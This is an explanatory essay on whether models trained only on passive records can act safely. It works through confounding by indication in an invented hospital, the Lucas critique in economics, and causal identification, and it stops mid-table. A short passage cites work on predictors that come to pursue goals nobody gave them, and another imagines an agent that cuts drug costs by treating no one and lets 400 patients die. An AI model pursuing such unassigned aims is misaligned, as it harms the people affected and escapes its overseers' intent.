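# Can models trained only to predict act safely once their actions change the world?

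## What changes when a model that only predicts begins to act?

Passive training means fitting a model to records of what others did and saw, without the model influencing those records. Credit scores fitted to old loans and hospital mortality calculators are built this way. A language model also gets most of its early training this way, by predicting the next word of text that people have already written. Such models can forecast very well. Problems begin when someone acts on the forecasts or lets the model choose the actions, because the records come from a world where other people chose the actions for their own reasons.

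In their machine learning textbook *Patterns, Predictions, and Actions*, Hardt and Recht (2021) ask whether 16-year-old drivers have more accidents than 18-year-olds. We can answer that from accident records, but it is much harder to tell whether a higher legal driving age would reduce traffic deaths. An 18-year-old who has been driving for only two months may be unusually cautious, or may live where traffic is different. Because the people in the records chose when to start driving, their accident rates may differ from those of people forced to wait by a new law.

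A policy is a rule that determines which action to take in each situation, whether a doctor, a central bank or a piece of software follows it. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) represents a policy as a function from what an institution knows about a person to a decision about that person. A common policy is to treat everybody whose predicted risk exceeds some threshold. The paper also points out that such predictions usually already depend on somebody's policy. For example, a model that predicts heart disease predicts it among patients whose doctors follow particular protocols for tests and drugs.

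### A hospital example

Suppose a hospital sees 1,000 patients a year with the same disease, and half of the cases are severe. The doctors can tell at the bedside who is severe, but nobody writes it down. The records hold only whether each patient got the treatment and whether the patient died. Doctors treat 90% of the severe patients and 10% of the mild ones, with these results:

| Patients | Number | Death rate | Deaths |
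|---|---|---|---|
| Severe, treated | 450 | 40% | 180 |
| Severe, untreated | 50 | 60% | 30 |
| Mild, treated | 50 | 10% | 5 |
| Mild, untreated | 450 | 20% | 90 |

The treatment cuts the death rate by 20 percentage points in severe cases and by 10 in mild ones. Without the severity column, though, the records show only that 185 of the 500 treated patients died (37%), compared with 120 of the 500 untreated patients (24%). Under current practice, 305 of the 1,000 patients die (30.5%).

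A model fitted to these records, however many years they cover, will forecast a 37% risk of death for a treated patient and 24% for an untreated one. Both figures are exactly right as long as the hospital keeps choosing whom to treat in the same way. If the model instead picks whichever action has the lower forecast death rate, it stops all treatment. The forecast is then 240 deaths per thousand patients, but 400 die, because without treatment 60% of the 500 severe patients die and so do 20% of the 500 mild ones. Treating everyone would have resulted in 250 deaths.

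More accuracy would not have helped. In the old records, being untreated was a sign of mild disease because of how doctors chose whom to treat, and nine in ten untreated patients had mild disease. Once the software withholds treatment from everyone, being untreated no longer indicates severity, and half of the untreated patients have severe disease.

Severity is a confounder here because it affects both the action and the outcome, so the two correlate beyond any effect of the action. In medicine, this is called confounding by indication. Sjoding, Luo and colleagues (2015), in *When do confounding by indication and inadequate risk adjustment bias critical care studies?*, used simulations to study how far it could lead researchers to dismiss a treatment as ineffective or even harmful. According to *Identifying the consequences of dynamic treatment strategies* (2010), the choice of a decision-maker,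 such as a doctor, can reflect private information that also predicts the outcome, so the same choice may lead to different outcomes when someone else makes it.

### Seeing an action and setting it

The standard tool for keeping the two questions apart is the structural causal model, a set of equations that gives each variable from its direct causes and some random noise. Hardt and Recht suggest thinking of it as a computer program that generates the data. Write X for treatment and Y for death, and the hospital's program has three lines:

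1. Draw severity: severe with probability 0.5, otherwise mild.
2. Set X from severity: treat with probability 0.9 if severe, 0.1 if mild.
3. Draw Y from severity and X, using the death rates in the table.

Running the program many times gives the observational distribution, which is what the records sample. To get P(Y = 1 | X = 1), the death rate among patients who happen to have received treatment, keep only the runs in which X came out as 1. An intervention, written do(X = 1), edits the program instead. It deletes line 2, puts "X := 1" in its place and runs everything again, which cuts the link between treatment and whatever used to determine it. The outcomes now follow the interventional distribution. For the hospital the two calculations are

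P(Y = 1 | X = 1) = 0.9 × 0.40 + 0.1 × 0.10 = 0.37

P(Y = 1 | do(X = 1)) = 0.5 × 0.40 + 0.5 × 0.10 = 0.25

The two sums use the same death rates but weight them differently. The first uses the share of severe cases among treated patients, and the second uses their share among all patients. The edit also assumes that line 3 stays the same when someone rewrites line 2. The Lucas critique in economics is about when relations survive such a change in policy.

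Whether seeing a value and setting it lead to different estimates depends on what causes what. In a hypothetical population from Hardt and Recht, lack of exercise causes both excess weight and heart disease. Seeing that a person is overweight doubles their estimated risk of heart disease from 1/6 to 1/3, but making everybody overweight leaves the risk at 1/6. When Hardt and Recht change the population so that weight influences exercise instead, the two calculations give the same result.

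The gap can also be much wider than in the hospital. *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* (Park and Lee, 2026) describes a clinic where physicians give one drug to the oldest fifth of patients, who never recover whichever drug they take, and a second drug to everyone else. A free parameter in the model sets how much worse the second drug is. When it is 0.1, the clinic's records show that 0% of patients recover on the first drug and 37.5% on the second. If every patient took the same drug, 40% would recover on the first and 30% on the second.

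Even a very capable model could not detect the problem from the first hospital's records alone. In a second, hypothetical hospital, doctors assign the treatment by coin toss, severity makes no difference, and the treatment raises the death rate from 24% to 37%. Its records look just like those of the first hospital, so a model fitted to either set gives the same forecasts and the same advice to withhold treatment. Following that advice would save 65 lives per thousand patients in the second hospital but cause 95 more deaths per thousand in the first.

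*2-Step Agent* (2026) makes a similar point about calibration, the property that forecasts match observed frequencies on average. In its example, a decision-maker infers a treatment's effect from a perfectly calibrated forecast. She gets an effect of +1 if she assumes the average past treatment level was 1, and −1 if she assumes it was −1. Better calibration cannot settle which is right. That requires something from outside the forecast, and the theory of causal identification specifies what would be enough.

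An experiment would be enough. If the first hospital tossed a coin for each patient, the coin would replace line 2 of the program, and the death rates would be 25% and 40%. A passively trained model might even learn to ask for such an experiment. *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models* (2023) calls passive learning inherently limited, but its agents, trained only to imitate experts, could work out new causal links by experimenting if they could intervene after training.

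### The same pattern in real records

Real hospitals produce data much like the invented hospital's. In *The hidden risk of round numbers and sharp thresholds in clinical practice*, Lengerich, Caruana and colleagues (2025) fitted mortality models to a 1989 database of pneumonia patients. A history of asthma was associated with 20% lower odds of death, and a history of chest pain with more than 30% lower odds. In three decades of intensive-care records from one hospital, patients with blood sodium above 155 (roughly, severe dehydration) had a lower estimated risk of death than patients at 145, the top of the healthy range. The researchers attribute this to aggressive treatment of the worst cases. They have no randomised comparison to confirm it, but in the newest records doctors do give more water and electrolytes around the level where the risk starts to fall. They argue that any accurate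 model of these data has learned that severe cases are safer than moderate ones, and could steer care away from the patients who need it most.

A 1997 model predicted which pneumonia patients would survive, and its makers hoped to use it to decide whom to send home. Patients with asthma looked safe because hospitals tended to rush them into intensive care. Later writers treated this as a failure of machine learning, but Lasko, Strobl and Stead (2024) argue in *Why do probabilistic clinical models fail to transport between sites* that the model correctly predicted survival with usual inpatient care, while its users wanted to know about survival at home without that care. The original researchers had stated their assumption that the two would be close for low-risk patients. A team that examined the problem in 2015 changed the asthma weight by hand, which, on Lasko and colleagues' reading, didn't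 fix the mismatch between what the model predicted and what its users wanted to know.

### Three ways in which acting breaks a learned pattern

In the hospital example, the patients, doctors and disease stay the same, but the old causes no longer determine the action. Treatment no longer depends on severity, so the forecast fails on the first day. Recording severity would have fixed the forecast.

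People also adapt to a new policy, so better data from before the change may not help. In October 2018 the United States changed its rules for allocating donor hearts, and patients on certain temporary heart pumps moved up the list. *Bridging Over Troubled Waters* (James and Smith, 2024) reports that the share of transplant recipients who had waited on a balloon pump, one of the favoured devices, then rose from 7.0% to 24.9%. Some increase was expected because the rule deliberately favoured these patients, but researchers disagree about whether doctors also gamed the system. One team found that balloon-pump patients looked much the same before and after the change, which is evidence against gaming. Another found that their risk while waiting was comparable to that of lower-priority patients on high-dose drugs, and suspected that the priority itself had encouraged doctors to use pumps where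 drugs might have been enough. No AI was involved, but on either account, a model that had learned before 2018 what a balloon pump implies about a patient would have been applied to a different mix of patients afterwards.

Once a model acts, it also influences its own later inputs and training data. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) gives a hypothetical example. A model gives a certain kind of transplant patient a 9% chance of survival. The hospital reserves its artificial-lung machines for patients with a chance above 10%, so these patients don't get one and die. After retraining, the model puts their chance at 0%.

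Something similar would happen at the invented hospital. After a year under the model, its new records contain no treated patients, so treatment is no longer in their support, the set of situations and actions that the data contain. Pooling old and new records would do little to fix this. With one original year and one year under the model, the untreated death rate is 34.7%, still below the 37% for treated patients, so the model keeps withholding treatment. It would take three years under the model, and 285 extra deaths, before the pooled untreated rate exceeded 37% and the model recommended treatment. Language models can run into a faster version of this problem without retraining, because each word a model writes becomes part of its input for the next.

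These three effects can occur together, and a single deployment is enough to start them. Using a model in decisions is itself an intervention, an idea that *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* traces back at least to the 1990s.

### What "safely" means here

From here on, a model acts safely if its forecasts of an action's consequences stay accurate under its own policy, losses stay bounded where the forecasts are wrong, and the model can detect which case it is in. The hospital model fails all three conditions. It forecast 24%, but the actual figure under its own policy was 40%. Nothing limited the damage, and the model could not detect that it was operating outside the conditions under which its forecasts held.

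A safer design could flag the effect of treatment as unresolved and leave the doctors' practice unchanged. Deaths would then stay at 305 per thousand, 55 more than under the best policy. Researchers have begun to test for this kind of restraint. *CausalDS* (Leban, Saarinen and Sun, 2026), a benchmark for AI systems that analyse data, includes questions that the available information cannot answer and counts only an abstention as correct.

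*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) also proposes a system that can abstain. Its predictor estimates how likely an output is to cause harm, and the system withholds the output if the predicted harm exceeds that of abstaining by more than a set margin. The design rightly treats releasing a prediction as an intervention. However, the paper's safety theorem concerns predictors that end up pursuing goals nobody gave them. It doesn't cover mistakes caused by a lack of data, such as the hospital model's, and the paper leaves open whether the data hold enough information to recognise a given hazard.

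An agent that predicts consequences correctly can also have bad aims. Bengio and colleagues distinguish predicting what an action will do from choosing actions to bring about an outcome, and a causal model supplies only the predictions. One agent could use the hospital's three-line program to save as many patients as possible, while another, built to spend as little as possible on drugs, could use the same program, treat nobody, and correctly predict the 400 deaths.

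## What is the Lucas critique, and when can past data still guide a new policy?

In the hospital example, the drug works equally well whoever prescribes it, so the death rates for severe and mild cases carry over to a new treatment rule. Economic policy is harder because households and firms decide what to do partly by guessing what the government or the central bank will do next, so a new policy also changes how they behave. The Lucas critique is the argument that a statistical model fitted under one policy can therefore predict the effects of another wrongly, however well it forecasts under the first.

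### Origins

The idea is older than its name. In 1938 the Norwegian economist Ragnar Frisch, commenting on early statistical models of the business cycle, called a relation autonomous if it would survive changes in other parts of the economy. Another Norwegian economist, Trygve Haavelmo, gave an example in 1944. By driving a car on a flat, dry road, we could measure very accurately how its top speed depends on the position of the accelerator pedal. A driver could use that relation, but it might fail as soon as any part of the car changed. In 1953 Jacob Marschak asked what a firm needs to know to choose its output when the government taxes its product. While the tax stays the same, past records of output and profit are enough. If the tax is about to change, the firm also has to know how the tax affects its profits, which it can't learn from records from a period with a single tax rate.

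In *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976), the American economist Robert Lucas criticized the large forecasting models that economists had begun to use for policy advice. These models included a Phillips curve, a fitted relation in which higher inflation goes with lower unemployment, and economists simulated how much unemployment would fall if inflation stayed higher permanently. Lucas accepted that the models forecast well in the short term, but he argued that this success was no evidence for the policy simulations, which "can, in principle, provide no useful information" about the effects of other policies. He wrote that earlier economists, including Marschak, had anticipated most of his criticisms.

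The forecasters' own habits gave Lucas's argument some support. They rarely used data from before 1947, often refitted their equations, and shifted an equation's constant term when its recent forecasts had been wrong. None of this would have been necessary if the parameters had been stable. Lucas suspected that they drifted partly because people kept adapting to changes in whatever they themselves were trying to forecast, though he noted that new technology can also cause drift.

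### The formal statement

The approach that Lucas criticised describes the economy with one equation:

y(t+1) = F(y(t), x(t), θ, ε(t))

The state of the economy is y, the policy is x, ε is a random shock, and θ is a set of parameters that economists estimate from past data. To compare policies, they keep θ fixed and feed in different values of x. Lucas put two equations in its place, one for policy and one for everything else:

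x(t) = G(y(t), λ, η(t))

y(t+1) = F(y(t), x(t), θ(λ), ε(t))

The parameter λ describes the policy rule, and η stands for random departures from it. The parameters in θ now depend on λ because they summarise how people make decisions, and sensible decisions depend on what people expect policy to be. A new rule therefore changes both x and the parameters that turn x into outcomes, while past data give the value of θ only under the old rule.

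Economists call a relation structural if it stays the same when the policy changes. A reduced-form relation is a pattern fitted to data that depends on both the structural relations and the policy in force at the time.

### An example with inflation

Suppose output rises above its normal level only when inflation is higher than people expected, because firms mistake a general rise in prices for extra demand for their own products:

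output = a × (inflation − expected inflation)

Suppose also that the central bank lets a share r of last year's inflation persist, plus a random surprise that averages zero. People know this, so they expect inflation of r times last year's figure. Substituting that into the first equation gives

output = a × inflation − a × r × last year's inflation

A statistician who sees only output and inflation will recover this second equation, and with enough data the estimates will be exact. With a = 1 and r = 0.5, the equation is output = inflation − 0.5 × last year's inflation. If the bank considers holding inflation at 4% permanently, the fitted equation predicts that output will be 4 − 2 = 2 points above normal every year. But once people expect 4%, inflation no longer surprises them, so the true gain is zero.

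The size of the false gain depends only on the bank's old habits:

| Old persistence r | Fitted equation | Forecast gain from 4% inflation | Gain once people expect 4% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | inflation | 4 points | 0 |
| 0.5 | inflation − 0.5 × last year's | 2 points | 0 |
| 0.9 | inflation − 0.9 × last year's | 0.4 points | 0 |

People and firms follow the same structural equation in all three rows. The coefficient on last year's inflation partly reflects the central bank's behavior, although the statistician believes that the coefficients describe the economy.

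How fast the forecast fails depends on what people know. If the bank moves from zero to 4% inflation without telling anyone, output rises by 4 points in the first year and by 2 points a year after that, as the fitted equation implies, for as long as people keep underestimating inflation by 2 points. If the bank announces the change and people believe it, output does not rise even in the first year. Lucas therefore thought that economists could predict the effects of a policy change only if it took the form of a rule that people understood. A series of unexplained decisions would also change behaviour, but economists could not use past data to predict how.

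Even the parameter a may not be fully structural, because it can change with how unpredictable inflation is, though not with how persistent it is. In the fuller version of the model that Lucas used, sellers see the price in their own market and have to guess how much of any rise is general inflation. The parameter a is then proportional to τ²/(τ² + σ²), where τ² is the variance of relative prices and σ² is the variance of unexpected changes in the general price level. If the two variances are equal, the fraction is 1/2. If a central bank's erratic policy then triples σ², the fraction falls to 1/4, which halves the effect of the same inflation surprise on output.

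These errors can be large, and they can understate a policy's effect as well as overstate it. In the 1960s the economists Robert Hall and Dale Jorgenson estimated how tax changes affect firms' purchases of equipment, implicitly treating each change as permanent. But a government fighting a recession offers a temporary tax credit, so that firms hurry to invest before it ends. Lucas calculated that a frequent but always short-lived credit could have about seven times the effect of a permanent one. For a credit that is typically off for five years and on for one, the ratio was 4.5. He assumed that firms adjust fully within a year, and he expected slower adjustment to reduce the ratio somewhat.

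### How this differs from confounding

Unlike the hospital's records, which left out severity, the inflation records are not missing a confounder. Suppose the central bank had tossed a coin every year and added a point of inflation whenever it came up heads. The experiment would show that a surprise point of inflation raises output by exactly one point, as the statistician's equation does.

Written as a program, the inflation example has three lines:

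1. People set expected inflation to r × last year's inflation.
2. Inflation is r × last year's inflation, plus a random surprise.
3. Output is inflation − expected inflation.

An intervention such as do(inflation = 4) replaces line 2 and leaves the other lines unchanged, which gives the right answer for a single surprise. But a new policy rule changes line 2 and, once people understand it, line 1 as well. Lucas made this distinction himself. His argument concerns how the true structure differs before and after a policy change, so it would hold even if economists had estimated the old structure perfectly.

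Better records would also help less here than in the hospital. If surveys recorded what people expected, the statistician could fit the structural equation in line 3 directly, but would still have to work out what people will expect under a rule nobody has tried. A real policy can have both problems at once.

### When a change is too small to matter

If old data mislead because expectations change, they should still be safe for evaluating a policy change that doesn't change expectations. In *Modest policy interventions*, Leeper and Zha (2003) worked out when this holds. In their theoretical model, the money supply grows either slowly or quickly. People can't see which regime they are in, so they use Bayes' rule to infer it from money growth. A policy action has a direct effect, calculated as if people's beliefs about the regime stayed the same, and a further effect if those beliefs change.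 A model fitted to data from one regime captures only the direct effect. Leeper and Zha call an intervention modest if its direct effects stay within the range that ordinary policy surprises produce, well short of two standard deviations.

They then compared two interventions of equal total size in a world where money grows by about 3% a year in one regime and 13% in the other. The first added two-thirds of a standard deviation to money growth every month for four years. People's confidence that they were still in the slow regime fell from 98% to 4%. This change in expectations lowered output by nearly 4%, which cancelled the direct gain. The second added eight standard deviations a month for four months and then stopped. People decided almost at once that the regime had changed, but they returned to their old view when the burst ended, and after four years the effect of expectations was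 very small. A fixed model's predictions can therefore be less accurate for a small, persistent change than for a large, brief one.

When Leeper and Zha matched the two regimes to American money growth since 1959 (6.4% and 9.4% a year), even the four-year intervention hardly changed people's beliefs. Output rose by 4% and the price level by 19%, almost entirely through the intervention's direct effect. They concluded that old data can reliably guide many of the choices the Federal Reserve, the American central bank, routinely considers.

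That reassurance assumes that people firmly believe in the current regime at the start and consider only alternatives that resemble past ones. Leeper and Zha also draw on Leonid Hurwicz's 1962 point that a model is structural only with respect to some class of changes, and that the fewer assumptions it makes, the smaller that class is. Software that applies a new rule to every case, every day, is more like the four-year intervention than the four-month burst, even if each decision differs only slightly from what a person would have done.

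### Building a new rule from old announcements

Larger changes require information about how people react when they expect a different policy, which old data sometimes contain. Suppose a government pays a subsidy to owners of farmland. The subsidy raises the price of land by this year's subsidy plus 0.9 times the increase buyers expect next year. Under the old policy, half of the subsidy carries over from each year to the next, so a dollar of subsidy adds 1/(1 − 0.9 × 0.5) = 1.82 dollars to the price. If a new policy carries over 90% instead, a dollar of subsidy adds 1/(1 − 0.9 × 0.9) = 5.26 dollars, but a model fitted under the old policy would still forecast 1.82.

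Now suppose that the government had occasionally announced one-off payments in advance. The records show that a dollar promised for next year adds 90 cents to the price today, and a dollar promised for the year after adds 81 cents. Under the new policy, a dollar of subsidy today means that buyers can expect 90 cents next year, 81 cents the year after, and so on. Adding up the effects gives

1 + 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.81 × 0.81 + … = 5.26

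This answer is right even though nobody has tried the new policy, and the statistician can reach it without a theory of why buyers value land as they do.

McKay and Wolf (2023), in *What Can Time-Series Regressions Tell Us About Policy Counterfactuals?*, proved that the same approach works for a broad family of economic models. An older method imitates a new rule by surprising people afresh in every period, while they go on expecting the old one. McKay and Wolf instead combine shocks that all arrive at the start, including news about future policy, so that people expect the path that the new rule would produce. Their proof needs two assumptions:

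- The economy is linear, so that an effect doubles when its cause doubles and is the same in booms and slumps.
- Policy affects people only through the path they expect for the policy instrument, such as the interest rate. It makes no difference whether that path comes from a new rule or from an announced exception to the old one.

Many standard models satisfy the second assumption. It fails if the rule also changes what people can infer from a policy choice, as in models where the policymaker and the public have different information. Because the method assumes linearity, it is less suitable for changes that move the economy's long-run position, such as the proposed new inflation target of 4%.

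The method also needs a lot of data. To reproduce every possible policy path over, say, 40 quarters, economists would need to know the effects of 40 different kinds of policy shock. In the farmland example, someone who had seen announcements only up to five years ahead would get 3.78 by adding up the known effects, instead of 5.26. McKay and Wolf asked how a slump in investment would play out under different monetary policies. They had two monetary shocks, one brief and one gradual, and looked for the combination that came closest to each new rule. Two shocks were enough to imitate several rules quite accurately, including one that targets total spending in the economy, but not one that fixes the interest rate.

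Economists still have to choose between treating a new policy as a series of surprises and treating it as a path announced at once. Wang (2026), in *Local projections identify the same policy counterfactuals as empirical and structural models*, finds that if American interest rates had started to rise in November 2021 instead of February 2022, inflation would have been lower but output would have fallen further. Wang considers repeated surprises most credible for short periods and moderate changes, because large, persistent surprises in one direction would suggest to people that the policy itself had changed. Announcing the whole path at once avoids this problem but usually requires more kinds of identified shock.

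Kitagawa and Martinalli (2026) ran into this limit in *Evidence-Based Policy Choice in Macroeconomics*. They used data up to the end of 2005 to choose the best path of American interest rates for the next two years. The path required large surprises in several consecutive quarters, which they concede makes it less credible that people would be surprised each time. When they switched from surprises to announcements and treated point estimates as exact, the recommended path changed in both shape and sign.

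### How much does it matter in practice?

Economists still disagree about the Lucas critique. In the 1970s, Keynesian economists doubted that it explained why inflation and unemployment had risen together, and tried to test whether people's behaviour had shifted with policy. Chatelain and Ralf (2020), in *How Macroeconomists Lost Control of Stabilization Policy*, argue that the critique held the field back by exaggerating how hard it is to estimate the effects of a policy that itself reacts to the economy. They argue that this discouraged economists for about two decades from using control theory, the mathematics of steering a system by feedback. Interest in control theory revived after 1993 with the success of the Taylor rule, a simple formula for setting interest rates.

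Economists can often estimate the effects of such a policy, and McKay and Wolf rely on this. But this answers a different objection from the one in the inflation example, where the statistician estimates everything correctly and still gets the wrong forecast. In the calculations above, the size of the problem ranges from almost nothing for American monetary policy to several-fold for a temporary tax credit. Both results come from theoretical models, but the difference is plausible because a temporary credit works by making firms expect worse terms next year, so a forecast that ignores expectations leaves out most of its effect.

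### A test on learned world models

*DSGE as a Structured World Model* (Xu, July 2026) tests whether neural networks have the same weakness. The networks serve as world models, which learn how an environment responds to actions so that an agent can try out plans in simulation. The benchmark, DSGE-Gym, uses dynamic stochastic general equilibrium (DSGE) models instead of a real economy. These are systems of equations, widely used by central banks, in which households and firms plan ahead and know the policy rule. The paper covers eight such economies, from one with 11 variables to a European Central Bank model with 230.

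Xu trained five kinds of model, from linear regression to transformers (the architecture behind language models), to predict next quarter's variables from this quarter's variables and the random shocks in between. The training data had ordinary shocks and a single policy rule. On new data of the same kind, errors were only about 0.004 to 0.08, scaled by each variable's normal variation. With shocks five times the normal size, errors were up to about 40 times higher. The most flexible models did worst. In the simplest economy, a transformer's error under these large shocks was 3.8, compared with 0.25 for linear regression.

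Xu also changed the policy rule, which is the situation the Lucas critique describes. As a remedy, the same kinds of learner trained on an equal number of examples that the DSGE model had simulated under many different policies and shock sizes. The transformer's errors after a change of rule were as follows:

| Economy and new rule | Trained under the old rule | Trained on simulated variety |
|---|---|---|
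| Basic economy, higher and more persistent public spending | 2.9 | 0.30 |
| Job-search economy, more generous unemployment benefits | 4.2 | 0.15 |
| Economy with new firms, lower cost of starting a firm | 15.1 | 0.30 |
| Economy with sticky prices, stronger reaction to inflation | 0.19 | 0.14 |
| Economy with two types of household, stricter control of debt | 0.28 | 0.18 |
| Two countries, interest rates react to the exchange rate | 0.18 | 0.18 |

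Xu's headline result is a 10- to 280-fold reduction in error, and in one economy linear regression improved about 670-fold. These gains occur where the new rule moves the economy into states that the old data didn't contain, as in the first three rows. In the last three, the new rule keeps the economy within a narrower range of familiar states, and there was little error to reduce. In the European Central Bank's model, the varied training even raised the transformer's error from 0.16 to 0.25.

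The pattern suggests that unfamiliar states cause most of the very large errors. When the rule changed but the states stayed familiar, errors were about 0.2 to 0.3, well above those on ordinary data but far below 3 or 15. The benchmark therefore measures the combined effect of changed behaviour and unfamiliar states, and only changed behaviour is specific to the Lucas critique.

Approximate theory did not solve the problem. Xu tried a "first-order oracle", a linear approximation to the equations that generate the data. The approximation is accurate only near the economy's usual position, and under very large shocks in the basic economy its error was about 0.80, roughly twice that of a simple neural network with no economics built in. Penalising a network for violating the static equations, such as accounting identities, didn't help either. The network already satisfied those equations on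 its training data, and they do not determine how people weigh the present against the future.

The main limit of the experiment is that the same economic model generates both the simulated training data and the correct answers used in the test. The new policies in the test also lie within the range that the training data cover. The results show that networks can learn the effects of a policy from a perfect simulator, which no central bank has. Xu acknowledges this and warns that if the real economy differs from the model, the simulated data will be wrong exactly where no real data can correct them. The paper leaves two useful checks for later work, which are testing on a set of policies withheld from training and generating similarly varied data without an economic model. The simulations also assume that people understand each new rule, so the benchmark can't show how strongly real people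 would react.

### Why a new rule needs a new solution

Some relations stay the same when policy changes. For example, next year's stock of machines equals this year's stock, minus wear and tear, plus new purchases. A model that has learned this relation can still use it under a new policy by inserting the purchases that the policy leads to.

Prices, consumption and investment are different because they depend on what people expect for years ahead. In the farmland example, the subsidy today is one dollar under both policies, yet the land price rises by 1.82 dollars under the old policy and by 5.26 under the new one. More data on surprise changes under the old policy would only confirm the figure of 1.82.

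Theory can supply the missing figure. If a dollar of subsidy adds c dollars to the price, and a share r of the subsidy survives each year, then c has to satisfy

c = 1 + 0.9 × r × c

With r = 0.5, the solution is c = 1.82. After the switch to r = 0.9, we have to solve the equation again, which gives c = 5.26. The weight of 0.9 that buyers put on next year's price is structural here, and an economist who trusts the equation can recover it from the old values of c and r. In a full DSGE model, solving again means finding the behaviour of all households and firms together, so that their expectations match the results of their own decisions and the new rule.

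If the old records include announced policies, McKay and Wolf show how to work out these responses from them under their two assumptions, so Xu goes too far in describing solving the model again as the only legitimate way to obtain them. Neither method covers the period when people are still learning the new rule. In the inflation example, the gain from 4% inflation is 2 points a year while people forecast in the old way and zero once they have caught up. In between, the gain depends on how quickly they learn.

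## When can the effect of an action be worked out from observation alone?

We could work out an untried farm subsidy's effect on land prices from old announcements, but only with two added assumptions. Identification theory, much of which the computer scientist Judea Pearl built, is the study of which assumptions, added to which records, determine the effect of an action. Pearl's *The Do-Calculus Revisited* (2012) calls an effect identifiable under a set of assumptions if any two models that satisfy them and generate the same data also give the same effect. To show that an effect is not identifiable, we therefore need only two models that satisfy the assumptions and generate the same data but give different effects. The two hospitals with matching records were such a pair, since the treatment saved lives in one and caused deaths in the other.

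### Same correlations, different effects

The assumptions usually take the form of a causal diagram, in which an arrow runs from each variable to those it directly affects. Imagine a control panel with three lights, A, B and C, each on half of the time. B matches A 90% of the time, and C matches B 80% of the time. At least two wirings would produce this:

- **Chain, A → B → C.** A comes on at random, B copies A with 10% errors, and C copies B with 20% errors.
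- **Fork, A ← B → C.** B comes on at random, A copies it with 10% errors, and C copies it with 20% errors.

Someone who only watches the panel will see each combination of lights as often under one wiring as under the other. Under both, C is on 74% of the time when A is on (0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2). But if we force A on, C is on 74% of the time in the chain and only 50% of the time in the fork, where A affects nothing. Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2020) do the same arithmetic in *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* for a chain and its reverse, C → B → A, where forcing A on also leaves C at 50%.

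In all three diagrams, A carries no further information about C once we know B, and there are no other independences. Diagrams that imply the same independences are called Markov equivalent. *Equivalence and Synthesis of Causal Models* (Verma and Pearl, 1990) showed that two diagrams are equivalent exactly when they have the same links, ignoring direction, and the same colliders, which are variables with arrows coming in from two others that are not linked to each other.

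A collider can be detected in data, because in A → B ← C, A and C are independent and become related only among moments when B is in a given state. So we can sometimes tell from observation which way an arrow points. Verma and Pearl describe a procedure that recovers a diagram from data up to equivalence, as long as no independence in the data comes from effects that happen to cancel. The procedure can't help with the invented hospital, because a collider takes three variables and the hospital's records have only two, treatment and death.

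### The causal hierarchy theorem

Bareinboim and colleagues sort questions into three layers. The lowest is about what we observe, the next about what happens when we intervene, and the highest about counterfactuals, such as whether a patient who died after treatment would have survived without it. They prove, in their causal hierarchy theorem, that for almost every structural causal model, complete knowledge of one layer leaves some questions in the layer above unanswered. "Almost every" means that a model drawn at random from any smooth distribution has zero probability of being an exception.

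Observations alone never determine the effect of an action. Whatever the true model is, some other model produces the same observations but different effects. If the observed variables are related, we can build a model in which one hidden variable determines all of them and none affects any other. This model fits the data perfectly, but in it, intervening on one variable never changes another.

If the variables look unrelated, a rival can contain an effect that never shows. Bareinboim and colleagues give an example that amounts to four equally common types of patient:

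| Type | Treated in the records? | Outcome in the records | Outcome if treated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Dies | Dies |
| 2 | Yes | Recovers | Recovers |
| 3 | No | Recovers | Recovers |
| 4 | No | Dies | Recovers |

Suppose treating everyone would raise the recovery rate from 50% to 75%, but the only patients who would benefit are the ones who never got the treatment. The treatment looks useless in the observed data, because half of the treated patients recover and so do half of the untreated ones.

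More observational data or computing power can't get around the theorem, because observations don't contain the missing information. *The Causal Description Gap* (2026) constructs a family of models in which the missing information about interventions grows with the square of the number of variables, even with infinite observational data.

A neural network flexible enough to represent the true causal mechanism may still not learn it from observations alone. *The Causal-Neural Connection* (Xia, Lee and colleagues, 2021) shows this mathematically for neural causal models, which are structural causal models in which a neural network computes each variable from its causes and random noise. For any structural causal model with finitely many possible values, some neural causal model matches it on observations, interventions and counterfactuals. But training on observations only rewards a match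 on observations. Many networks achieve that match while predicting different effects of interventions, and nothing in the training favours the correct one. The theorem applies less directly to language models, because their training text includes reports of experiments.

Bareinboim and colleagues stress that their result still allows effects to be learned from observational data. Learning them requires someone to supply assumptions, and much of the field studies how few are enough.

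### Adjusting for a recorded cause

If no hidden variable affects two or more of the recorded ones, then a correct diagram and the observational distribution are enough to compute every effect. The most common formula is adjustment:

P(y | do(x)) = Σ P(y | x, z) P(z), summed over all values of z

In the hospital, x is the treatment, y is death and z is severity. Suppose the hospital starts to write severity down. The formula then follows in three steps:

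1. Split the death rate by severity: P(y | do(x)) = Σ P(y | do(x), z) P(z | do(x)).
2. The treatment can't change how ill a patient was on arrival, so P(z | do(x)) is just P(z).
3. Among equally ill patients, nothing else affects both treatment and death, so P(y | do(x), z) equals P(y | x, z).

The result no longer contains a do, so we can compute it from counts in the records:

Treat everyone: 0.5 × 180/450 + 0.5 × 5/50 = 25%

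Treat no one: 0.5 × 30/50 + 0.5 × 90/450 = 40%

These are the correct figures, and nobody had to run an experiment.

The general condition is the back-door criterion. The variables in z must not be effects of the action, and they must block every path between action and outcome that has an arrow pointing into the action. In the hospital example, the only such path is treatment ← severity → death. Adjusting for a patient's blood pressure a week after treatment would violate the criterion and could hide part of the treatment's effect.

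Adjustment also needs support, meaning that the data must include both treated and untreated patients at each level of severity. If the doctors had treated every severe patient, there would be no untreated severe cases, and the 30/50 in the second calculation would become 0/0.

Poor measurement is a less obvious problem. Suppose the hospital records a nurse's impression of severity, which is right for nine patients in ten, with random errors. Adjusting for this impression gives death rates of 32.3% if everyone gets the treatment and 30.2% if no one does. These rates are much closer to the truth than the raw 37% and 24%, but the treatment still looks harmful because, among patients the nurse calls mild, half of the treated ones are really severe, compared with about one in eighty of the untreated ones.

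### Working around a hidden cause

Sometimes we can identify an effect even though nobody recorded the confounder. Suppose that severity is missing again, but the hospital has a faulty dispensing machine. For one patient in ten, at random, it does the opposite of what the doctor ordered. The records list the order, whether the patient actually received the drug, and whether the patient died:

| Doctor's order | Drug received? | Death rate |
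|---|---|---|
| Treat | Yes | 37% |
| Treat | No | 56% |
| Don't treat | Yes | 13% |
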